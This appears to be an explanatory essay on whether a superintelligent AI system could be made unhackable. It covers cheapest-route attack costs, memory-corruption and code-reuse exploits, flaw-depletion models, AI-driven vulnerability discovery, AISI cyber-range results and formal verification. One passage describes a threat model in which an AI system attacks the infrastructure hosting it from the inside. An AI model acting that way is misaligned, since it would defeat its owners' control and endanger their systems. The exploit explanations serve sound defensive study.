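# Could a superintelligent AI system be made unhackable? Software, hardware and human weaknesses compared

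## What it means to call a system unhackable

To hack a computer system is to make it do something its owner has forbidden, such as revealing a private file or running a stranger's program. Computer security is the practice of preventing this. People have long asked whether anyone could build a system that nobody can hack. AI adds to the question because developers own trained models that thieves and foreign governments would like to copy, and because attackers can use such models to find security flaws. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, would be both an especially attractive target and an especially powerful tool for attackers.

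In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has forbidden. An exploit is an input or action that uses such a flaw. The attack surface consists of all the points where an attacker can influence or observe the system.

Suppose a company sells answers from an AI model over the internet. An ordinary program on a server receives each customer's message and passes it to the model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a very large file. Racks of specialised chips do the computing. A dozen employees have administrator rights, so they can log in to any machine, install software and copy files. The attack surface of this service includes the box where customers type, the channel that delivers software updates, the chips and their power supply, and the administrators' email.

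### What the owner wants to protect

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) gave US agencies a way to rate their systems by confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST, the US standards institute, uses only those three words to define *security objective* in its glossary.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people the owner has authorised. The AI company loses it when a rival obtains the weights. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. The company loses it when an intruder edits the weights so that the model gives bad advice. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* records the standard's definition of a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information". An attacker can cause this loss by flooding the server until customers get no answers,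 without reading or altering anything.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. A server sealed in concrete, with no power or cables, keeps its data confidential, but no one can use it. Anyone can build an unhackable machine if it doesn't have to be available, so a claim of perfect security means little unless it specifies which property is secure.

Security also differs from reliability. Suppose that the company's server mishandles one message in every thousand trillion, and that customers send a hundred million messages a day. Customers would trigger the fault by chance about once in 27,000 years, so an engineer who cared only about reliability would rightly ignore it. But an attacker who reads the code and works out which message triggers the fault can send that message today. According to *Paranoia is a Virtue*, a section of a guide to writing secure programs, the main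 difference between secure and ordinary programming is that some users deliberately look for rare situations.

In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Gwern describes the same gap as a habit of mind. Ordinary users check that their everyday inputs give the right result and forget about all the others. He quotes an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which a children's ant farm came with a card to post to the manufacturer for a supply of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

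### A claim with four parts

"Unhackable" is therefore an incomplete word. The complete claim reads:

> System S keeps property P against every attacker in class A, provided that assumptions M hold.

Calling a system unhackable means claiming that a property P of a system S will stay true against an attacker A, given a set of assumptions M. S has a stated boundary, so that it is clear what counts as part of the system. Engineers who want to prove something about P need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A is defined by the threat model, which lists what the attacker can do, know and touch. M includes everything the argument takes for granted, such as that the chips add numbers correctly.

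The claim gets stronger as the class A widens and weaker as the list of assumptions M grows. If an assumption in M turns out to be false, the system may still be safe, but there is no longer a reason to believe it is. *Security Mindset*, an essay on this style of reasoning, argues that finding and patching flaws could go on forever, and that a secure system needs a positive argument with a conclusion worth having and as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. Even if each assumption independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is about 90% for ten assumptions and about 61% for fifty.

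MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also places the harder half of security in M. One of its characters uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining clever attacks and blocking them. The rarer skill is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

Whether superintelligence matters depends on the choice of A. If the company defines its attackers by skill, as "anyone no better than the best human hackers", the guarantee doesn't cover a smarter attacker. If it defines them by access, as "anyone who can send messages to the server and do nothing else", the guarantee has to cover every possible message, no matter who writes it. A limit on computing power also holds up well against a smarter attacker. The common cipher AES, in its smallest version, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion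 keys a second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all. Greater intelligence would help only if the cipher contains a shortcut that nobody has found, so M has to include the assumption that there is none.

Two readings of the claim that the AI company's service is unhackable show how far the answer can move:

| | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The program that receives customers' messages | The whole service: software, chips, model and administrators |
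| Property P | Integrity: no message makes the server run an outsider's instructions | Confidentiality: no outsider ever obtains the weights |
| Attackers A | Anyone who can send messages, however intelligent | Anyone, including people who can enter the building or bribe staff |
| Assumptions M | The chips behave as their manual describes, and the specification omits nothing important | Almost none |
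| Unhackable? | Possibly | No |

The wide claim fails even if the system has no technical flaw, because administrators must be able to copy the weights to make backups, and a single administrator could choose to steal them. The narrow claim may well be achievable, since the receiving program has one job and a definite set of possible inputs. But the company could make the narrow claim truthfully and still have its weights stolen.

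### The AI as target and the AI as attacker

In the running example hackers attack an AI system, but an AI can also do the hacking, and its victim might be a hospital network with no AI in it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with industry leaders, officials and other experts, covers both situations and a mixture of the two, in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts ranked the study of such self-attacks fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. An AI that attacks its host starts from a better position than an outside hacker because it already runs on its owner's machines, often with some permissions, so a threat model that assumes an outsider is the wrong one.

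The four-part definition applies to all these cases. So does any guarantee that covers every possible input, because it holds however intelligent the attacker is. Other arguments depend on whether the target or the attacker has an AI model. A trained model adds weak points of its own to a target that contains it, and AI makes attacks cheaper for an attacker who has it.

Capability also protects an AI system less than one might expect, because the model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without having to outwit the model. A very capable model could rewrite the server's software to be more secure, but the protection would then come from the new software, which would work equally well for a system with no AI in it.

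### The cheapest route

Attackers choose where to attack. If a system has n separate routes to the same prize, and route i costs an attacker cᵢ, then the cost of breaking in is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Closing one route raises C only as far as the next cheapest. The costs in this table are invented, and the prize is a copy of the company's weights:

| Route | Skilled human team | Highly capable AI |
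|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the server's software | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Tricking an administrator out of a password | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| A crafted message that makes the model misuse its own access | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Tampering with the chips | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The human team breaks in through the software, which costs $100,000. Suppose the company now makes the software impossible to break into at any price. The cost of breaking in rises only to $250,000, the price of the administrator's password. If the company had instead spent the same effort on tamper-proof chips, the cost would have stayed at $100,000, because the team would still have gone through the software.

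The second column assumes that AI cuts the cost of some routes far more than others, most of all the search for software flaws. Perfect software then raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $1,000 to $40,000, a fortyfold increase, compared with two and a half times for the human team. An attacker will still change route, but this is a poor reason to leave the software as it is. The owner's gain depends on how much more the next route costs, and on these numbers that gap is wider for a capable AI attacker. With other numbers it could shrink. If AI made deception nearly free, for example, perfect software would add very little protection.

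Real break-ins usually take several steps, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its steps. Several routes may share a step, so a defender can raise the cost of all of them by making that step harder. The first three routes in the table would normally end with sending a huge file out over the network. If strict limits on outgoing traffic added $500,000 to each of them, the cheapest route would cost the human team $600,000 and the AI team $501,000. Both figures are higher than they would be with perfect software.

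The formula assumes that attackers know the cost of every route in advance. A real attacker may waste months on the wrong one, so C is best read as a minimum, though an owner would be unwise to count on such mistakes. C also applies to only one security property at a time. For example, an attacker who only wants to stop the service can ignore all four routes and cut a cable.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also spread their priorities across several layers. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states first. Their top ten also includes better methods for generating secure code, formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification), tamper-resistant hardware for model weights and tighter permissions for AI agents. Personnel vetting is on the agenda but outside the top ten. These priorities are opinions, not measurements,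 and the paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

### The Hotz–Yudkowsky exchange

A public argument from 2023 shows what happens when people leave the four parts unstated. That August, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, who became known at 17 for unlocking the original iPhone and later won hacking contests, according to USENIX's *George Hotz*. They mostly discussed how fast AI would advance and whether superintelligent systems could cooperate with one another. The dispute over unhackable software arose in the comments under *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

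One commenter there remarked that the world has enough undiscovered software flaws for an attacker to break into almost any valuable target. Another replied that if programmers used formal verification to prove their software free of every class of error, no message could compromise it, "regardless of the intelligence or capability of the attacker". Because this work is absurdly laborious for people, the commenter proposed that AI systems restate existing software module by module in a formal language and that humans inspect the result. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the chip, would also need rewriting. A captive superintelligence, given the source code and the compiler, would then try to break in.

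Commenters in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* disputed different parts of this claim. One asked whether a superintelligence wouldn't just switch to a physical attack. That widens A, and the defender of verification immediately conceded that the contest would then be one of robots and weapons. Another objected that formal specifications are extremely difficult to write, which casts doubt on whether anyone can state P for real software.

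The hardware objection is more fundamental. This commenter wrote that software is an abstraction that no chip implements perfectly, so some exploits work even though they should be impossible at the software level. This objection challenges M without assuming a different attacker. If a message sent over the network can make a chip misbehave, the proof's guarantee no longer holds, even against a remote attacker. "Any possible message" was a fair description of what a proof covers, but the same commenter's broader claim that such software would resist "any technical means" went too far, because making a chip misbehave is a technical means.

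The commenter credited the case for proven software to Hotz, but Hotz's own account is much less favorable to it. The day after the debate, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), reported in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the two had disagreed about AIs using Coq and Lean, languages in which a programmer can write proofs for a machine to check. He thinks people avoid these languages because finding a working program is harder in them, not because of any human limitation. He expects machines to become better programmers than he is but still write bugs. "If you are writing 0 bugs, you are coding too slowly", he argues, and a competitor will win.

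That argument is about what people will pay for and doesn't settle what is possible. It applies most strongly to large products that change every week, and much less to a small program that guards something valuable and rarely changes. For the program that receives the AI company's messages, for example, a slow and careful rewrite might cost little compared with the loss of the weights.

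## Software flaws, and whether they can all be found and fixed

A customer's message can take over the AI company's server only if the program that receives it has a flaw that the message can reach. In *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, the programmer maraoz describes a software vulnerability as a mismatch between what the programmer intended and what the program does. One example in the essay is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on a blockchain. In 2016 it lost about $50 million because its code let an attacker repeat a withdrawal many times within a single transaction, which its developers hadn't anticipated.

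### From memory errors to weird machines

Many of the most serious mismatches concern memory. A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Some cells hold a program's instructions and others hold its data, both stored as numbers. Suppose the company's receiving program sets aside 200 cells for a customer's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking the length. A name of 300 characters fills the 200 cells and overwrites the next 100. Those 100 cells may hold a return address, the number that determines which instruction the chip runs after it copies the name.

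If the extra characters are random, the program will probably crash. An attacker instead chooses them so that the new return address points back into the name, whose characters also work as instructions. The chip then runs those instructions with all the permissions of the receiving program. An attack that makes a computer run the attacker's data as instructions is called code injection.

A related error occurs when a program gives up some memory cells for reuse but goes on using their old address. If the attacker's data has since filled those cells, the program treats that data as its own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an error of this kind that had been in the Firefox browser for 20 years. A web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows was enough to trigger another Firefox flaw, because the browser stored a number in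 16 binary digits, which can't represent anything larger than 65,535.

Chip makers and operating system developers found a good defense against code injection. The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. An attacker's message lands in a writable region, so the chip will not run it.

But the attacker still controls the return address and can point it at instructions already in the program. A large program contains many short fragments that each do one small thing, such as adding two numbers or copying a memory cell, and then jump to the next address on a list. The attacker supplies the list, which is only data. In the right order, the fragments can carry out almost any computation. Researchers call this a weird machine, meaning unintended computing power that an attacker obtains by controlling a legitimate program with crafted input.

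Weird machines are hard to block because the program contains no foreign instructions to detect. Operating systems shuffle the location of code in memory so that attackers don't know which addresses to use, but a second flaw that reveals one address can undo the shuffling. Such defences make the attack harder but leave the original error in place.

Removing the error works better. A programmer can add the missing length check, or write the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out most memory errors automatically. Rust would not have prevented the attack on The DAO, because its code had no memory error. Mathematical proofs can rule out more classes of flaw.

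### The case that flaws will run out

Every software flaw is in code that people wrote, changed or combined. A program of fixed size therefore has a limited number of flaws, and anyone who can edit the program can remove them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), by Firefox's chief technology officer Bobby Holley, concludes from this that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

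Holley argues that if AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can search a whole program for them. Until recently, skilled people could find flaws that automated tools missed. That helped attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders had to cover everything. Holley reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could find every category of flaw that people can find, but found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He therefore doubts that later models will discover new kinds of flaws that people can't understand, since people designed Firefox in modules that they could reason about.

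The premise is sound, but the inference about later models is weaker. A model about as skilled as the best people will mostly find what they could find, which is little evidence of what a much more capable model would find. Some flaws also arise from the way parts of a program interact. Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old Firefox flaw that depended on several rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. These numbers are finite too, but a defender has no complete list of flaws and so can't tell when the last one has been fixed.

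### A model of depletion

A simple model shows how thorough the defender has to be. Suppose a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each one with probability a. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw is therefore

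P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ.

If a piece of software has 1,000 flaws, a defender who finds 95% of them misses about 50. An attacker who finds only 5% of all the flaws will find two or three of those 50 on average, and has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

| Defender finds | Attacker finds | Unfixed flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
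| 99% | 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A defender who is nineteen times as thorough as the attacker still loses most of the time, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. But the defender's odds improve greatly when the share of flaws they find rises from 95% to 99.9%, which supports Holley's view that cheap discovery of flaws favours defenders. A superintelligent attacker can reasonably be treated as one that finds every flaw. More than half the time, it would beat a defender who has missed one flaw in a thousand, but it would have nothing to exploit in a program with no flaws left.

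The model overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because a single flaw is often not enough. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the compartment and another to get out of it. If each layer had 1,000 flaws of its own, the 92% in the table would fall to 84%, and the 39% to 15%. Layers therefore help most when the defender has already been thorough in removing flaws from each one.

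### When both sides use the same AI

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same AI, they'll tend to find the same flaws. In the original example, the defender misses 5% of the flaws that the attacker finds. If shared tools reduce this to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of holding an unfixed flaw drops from 92% to 22%. But the AI also makes the attacker better at searching. If it raises the share of all flaws that the attacker finds from 5% to 50%, the chance returns to 92%.

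There is some evidence that different researchers find the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, complained about this in May 2026. He said the private mailing list for Linux security had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

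When two teams find some of the same flaws, the overlap can be used to estimate how many remain, but only if the teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 200. Together the teams have found 140, leaving about 60. Two teams using the same AI will overlap more and miss the same flaws, so the estimate will be too low.

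An attacker with a different tool, or a later version of the same one, could find flaws that both teams missed, so it matters how long defenders have the best models to themselves. Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that other models are also very good at finding vulnerabilities, including one already on general sale. A defender with early access to a new model therefore probably has only a short head start.

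### When new code keeps arriving

Firefox and Linux change every week, so N isn't fixed. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders remove half of the existing flaws each month, the total falls from 1,000 to about 40 within a year. It then stays there, because defenders are removing flaws only as fast as programmers add them. An attacker with a 5% chance of finding each remaining flaw has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

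Stopping new flaws before release would help more than searching the old code harder. If checks on each change caught 95% of new flaws, only one a month would get through. The stock of flaws would settle at two, and the attacker's chance would drop to about 10%. Mozilla plans to have AI scan each change as programmers submit it.

AI could also increase the number of new flaws. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines people asking an AI to write a spreadsheet program when they need one and deleting it afterwards. Defenders would have little time to examine such a program, though so would attackers. In a footnote, Holley concedes that AI-written software might become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws could then multiply faster than anyone finds them. His claim that defenders can find every flaw depends on people keeping critical code understandable.

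### What AI bug-hunting has found

Firefox is the best-documented test so far. In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security flaws in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, of which 271 came from an initial search with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally judges severity from the kind of crash and assumes that a determined attacker could turn it into a working attack, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has built one.

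These results show that a heavily tested program can contain hundreds of flaws that experts missed over years of searching. Many more may remain, and Mozilla says it hasn't yet found them all.

Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which parts of a program inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making these templates unchangeable by default, instead of fixing each case separately. This one design change removed a whole family of attacks, including those that nobody had yet thought of. Mozilla's logs show that the AI tried this route many times without success.

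Results elsewhere are less dramatic. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mythos found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The essay calls the result real but not decisive, which seems right, since curl may have few flaws left or the model may be bad at finding those that remain.

The largest public count comes from Anthropic (2026). The company uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about 12%.

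| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws that Claude produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports that went to maintainers after this check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports that went to maintainers without it |
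| All reports | 5,087 | The two kinds of report together |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

The headline figure counts reports, and 63% of them reached maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, including flaws that someone had already reported and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't examined, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that three of the totals were lower in November than in October because the company stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

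### Why patching lags

Somebody has to reproduce each reported flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and test it. Changing a few lines can slow a program down, break other programs that depend on it or introduce a new flaw. If the flaw is in a shared component, the makers of every product that uses it must then release their own updates, and the products' owners must install them. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, so even the 629 flaws it counts as patched may remain on many machines.

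Maintainers object that AI has made flaws easier to find but left them with the harder work of assessing the reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the team behind OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, says it received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives up to 70. Over twelve months it handled a little over 400 vulnerability reports, of which 43 led to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An expert still had to assess the rest, and it is often harder to show that a suspected flaw can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

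Other projects have stopped rewarding reports of flaws, or refused them for a time. curl stopped paying rewards in January 2026, after a flood of poor AI-generated submissions. It then refused all security reports during July so that its maintainers could rest, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Google suspended its own reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October, as TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Many projects also have no reliable funding for upkeep, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

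Early in 2026 maintainers mostly objected to false reports. By the summer they were complaining that there were too many reports, many of them correct. Maintainers could handle the volume better with more staff and with AI that does more of the checking.

A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft supports the same conclusion. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Centrum.cz reports that there were 9,791 findings at the start and that each of the 99 reports came with a proposed fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. That is a much higher share than Anthropic's 12%, but six projects are a small sample, and the companies did much of the maintainers' work.

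In the depletion model, the lag reduces d, because a flaw counts as gone only when the defender has found it, fixed it and installed the fix. Suppose defenders find 95% of the flaws, maintainers fix 80% of those, and owners install 90% of the fixes. Then d is the product of the three, only 68%. If there are 1,000 flaws and an attacker finds 5% of them, the attacker is virtually certain to know of at least one that is still unfixed. The problem is worse when both sides use the same AI, because the attacker is then likely to find the flaws that are waiting in the maintainers' queue.

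Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Maintainers therefore try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn scattered public clues into working exploits, which makes this secrecy less useful. If he's right, owners have less time to install a fix, even if defenders find most flaws first.

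### How capable AI attackers have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its results during 2026 show how quickly the attacker's side has improved:

| Range | Date | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
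| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Zero Energy is more demanding because its designers planted no route in. The models identified attack paths that nobody had planted, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*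 and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

These figures overstate what the same models could do against a well-run company today. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.

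But real networks have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as forgotten old systems. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Haigh also expects comparable abilities to appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. He bases this on AISI's estimate that such models trail the best ones by four to six months. In 2025 AISI estimated the gap at six to ten months, and it cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability after the same delay. If they do, defenders with early access to a new model have about half a year to use it to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Anthropic's count suggests that half a year is too short for most open-source projects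 at their present pace.

### Devices that never receive patches

For some systems the time for patching has already run out. A manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting an old router, or a hospital may run a scanner whose software it isn't allowed to change. Researchers can go on finding flaws in such a device, but nobody will remove them, so d is zero. (Some hardware flaws can't be patched even while the manufacturer still supports the product.)

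An abandoned device has a finite number of flaws, as Holley's premise requires, but that number never shrinks. Suppose that 20 flaws remain. An attacker who has a 5% chance of finding each flaw has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If a better AI raises the chance for each flaw to 20%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 99%. New models keep increasing the share of flaws that attackers can find. Fixes for newer products can also help attackers, because they often reveal flaws in code that the old device shares.

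The owner can still keep attackers from reaching the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. The article adds that until they do, organisations should assume attackers may already be inside.

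## Proving that software has no exploitable flaws

Defenders who search for flaws can't know when they have found the last one. Formal verification is instead a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, which means the program has none of the flaws that the specification rules out.

### A proof of a very small program

Programs that encrypt messages do much of their arithmetic with remainders. ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, constantly needs the remainder of a number after division by 3,329. Division is slow on most chips, so programmers replace it with multiplication. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, use a routine of this kind as a worked example. It takes a whole number x and computes

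q = ⌊1,290,168 · x / 2³²⌋

r = x − 3,329 · q

The half-brackets mean rounding down. Dividing by 2³² takes almost no work, since the chip only has to drop the last 32 binary digits. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² / 3,329 rounded up, so q should be the number of times 3,329 goes into x, and r should be the remainder.

**Specification.** A permitted input is any whole number x below 6,658, which is twice 3,329. For every such x, the routine must finish without an error and return the remainder of x divided by 3,329. The specification describes only the right answer, so it leaves out the multiplication trick used to compute it.

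The proof has to model how the chip does arithmetic. This routine stores each number in 64 binary digits, so it can't hold a product of 2⁶⁴ or more, or a negative result from a subtraction. A tool called Aeneas translates the routine from Rust into Lean, a proof assistant. In the translation, each step that could fail on the chip returns either a value or an error, and the proof has to show that the error never occurs.

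**Proof.** The key fact is that 3,329 × 1,290,168 = 2³² + 1,976.

- If x is at most 3,328, the product 1,290,168 · x is at most 2³² + 1,976 − 1,290,168, which is below 2³². So q is 0 and r is x, as it should be.
- If x lies between 3,329 and 6,657, the product is at least 2³² + 1,976 and at most 2 · 2³² + 3,952 − 1,290,168. So q is 1 and r is x − 3,329, which is the right remainder and isn't negative.
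- No product reaches 2³³, so everything fits in 64 digits.

These few lines cover all 6,658 permitted inputs.

Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the proof assistant, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a correct proof passes even if an unreliable AI wrote it.

The theorem covers only permitted inputs. It doesn't cover values of x above about 14 trillion, for which the first multiplication would overflow. Any other part of the program that uses the routine therefore needs a proof that it passes only numbers below 6,658. In this way, proofs of small routines combine into proofs of large programs. Where a system receives messages from outside, no earlier routine can limit the inputs, so the permitted inputs must include every message that anyone could send.

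### What testing misses

Suppose the programmer had rounded the constant down to 1,290,167. Then 3,329 times the constant is 2³² − 1,353, which is slightly too small, and for x = 3,329 the routine returns 3,329 instead of 0. The routine is correct on the other 6,657 inputs, so a thousand random tests would miss the mistake 86% of the time. Anyone trying to prove the second case above would find that the proof fails at exactly x = 3,329.

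A computer could try all 6,658 inputs almost instantly, which for a routine this small would be about as good as a proof. But a routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, the same as the number of keys in the smallest version of AES, and no computer could try them all. A proof by cases doesn't have to get longer as the numbers get longer.

Ho and colleagues found errors of this sort when they verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. A check in the ML-KEM code required a number to be below 3,329, but the number could equal 3,329. Their AI agent produced the counterexample and then proved the corrected bound. In FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme, a function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of numbers were equal and 0 if they differed. It dropped 8 binary digits instead of 16, so it returned a nonzero value for many unequal lists. The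 program could then return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the message. A test that used only well-formed messages would have missed the error, because the function gave the right answer for equal lists.

Testing is still useful. The SymCrypt team had independently found a third error, in the SHA-3 code, by comparing the outputs of different implementations. Outside auditors had found the faulty check in ML-KEM. Ho and colleagues also check their specifications against official sample answers, because proving that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong.

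Software can be formally verified, although people sometimes think a theorem from the 1950s makes this impossible. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property. A defender only needs to prove that one program has the property, and is free to rewrite that program until they can.

Proofs also exist for some programs that look impossible to verify. To fill a list of 256 numbers, ML-KEM draws pseudo-random values from 0 to 4,095 and keeps those below 3,329. About 315 draws are enough on average, but there is no obvious upper limit, and an unlucky starting state might conceivably yield unusable values forever. Ho and colleagues rule this out with an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe. The generator scrambles 1,600 binary digits by a fixed rule that never turns two different states into the same one. Since there are finitely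 many states, the sequence must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains enough zeros to supply 86 usable values, so three full cycles fill the list. A cycle might take longer than the age of the universe, but the proof only requires it to be finite. An AI agent wrote the proof's 1,400 lines of Lean in less than an hour.

### Resistance to takeover for free

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a 2026 essay, argues that a specification for the AI company's receiving program doesn't need to list forbidden attacks, such as overlong names, altered return addresses and weird machines. Such a list could never be complete, because attackers invent new methods after the software has shipped.

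The argument runs by contradiction. Let B(i) be what the program does on input i, and let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows. A proof of correctness establishes that

B(i) is in S for every input i.

Suppose an attacker could inject and run arbitrary code. Then for any behaviour b that the machine can produce, there would be some input i with B(i) = b. If the specification forbids even one such behaviour, the attacker could choose an input that makes the program violate its specification. Since the program has been proved never to do this, no such attack exists, whatever its method, and the proof doesn't need to mention code injection.

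The essay's example is an online service that adds positive numbers. Its specification may state exactly which sum each request should produce, or only require that every output is positive. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the server could make it return zero, which would violate either specification. If the service had a flaw that allowed this, it could not be proved to meet either one.

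The same reasoning applies to attacks that don't inject code. If an attacker can overwrite a number the program has stored, either that number has no effect on what the program does, or changing it can push the program outside its specification, in which case the proof would have failed.

This is a good argument against the worry that a superintelligent attacker might think of a method no human has imagined. But how much protection it gives depends on how much the specification forbids. For example, the weak specification for the adding service would also be met by a service that runs any program a customer sends it, replies with the result if that is a positive number, and replies with 1 otherwise. If the AI company's weights were on the same server, a customer's program could steal them by returning them piece by piece, each piece coded as a positive number. The essay's conclusion would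 still hold, because the customer can't make the service return zero and so can't run *arbitrary* code.

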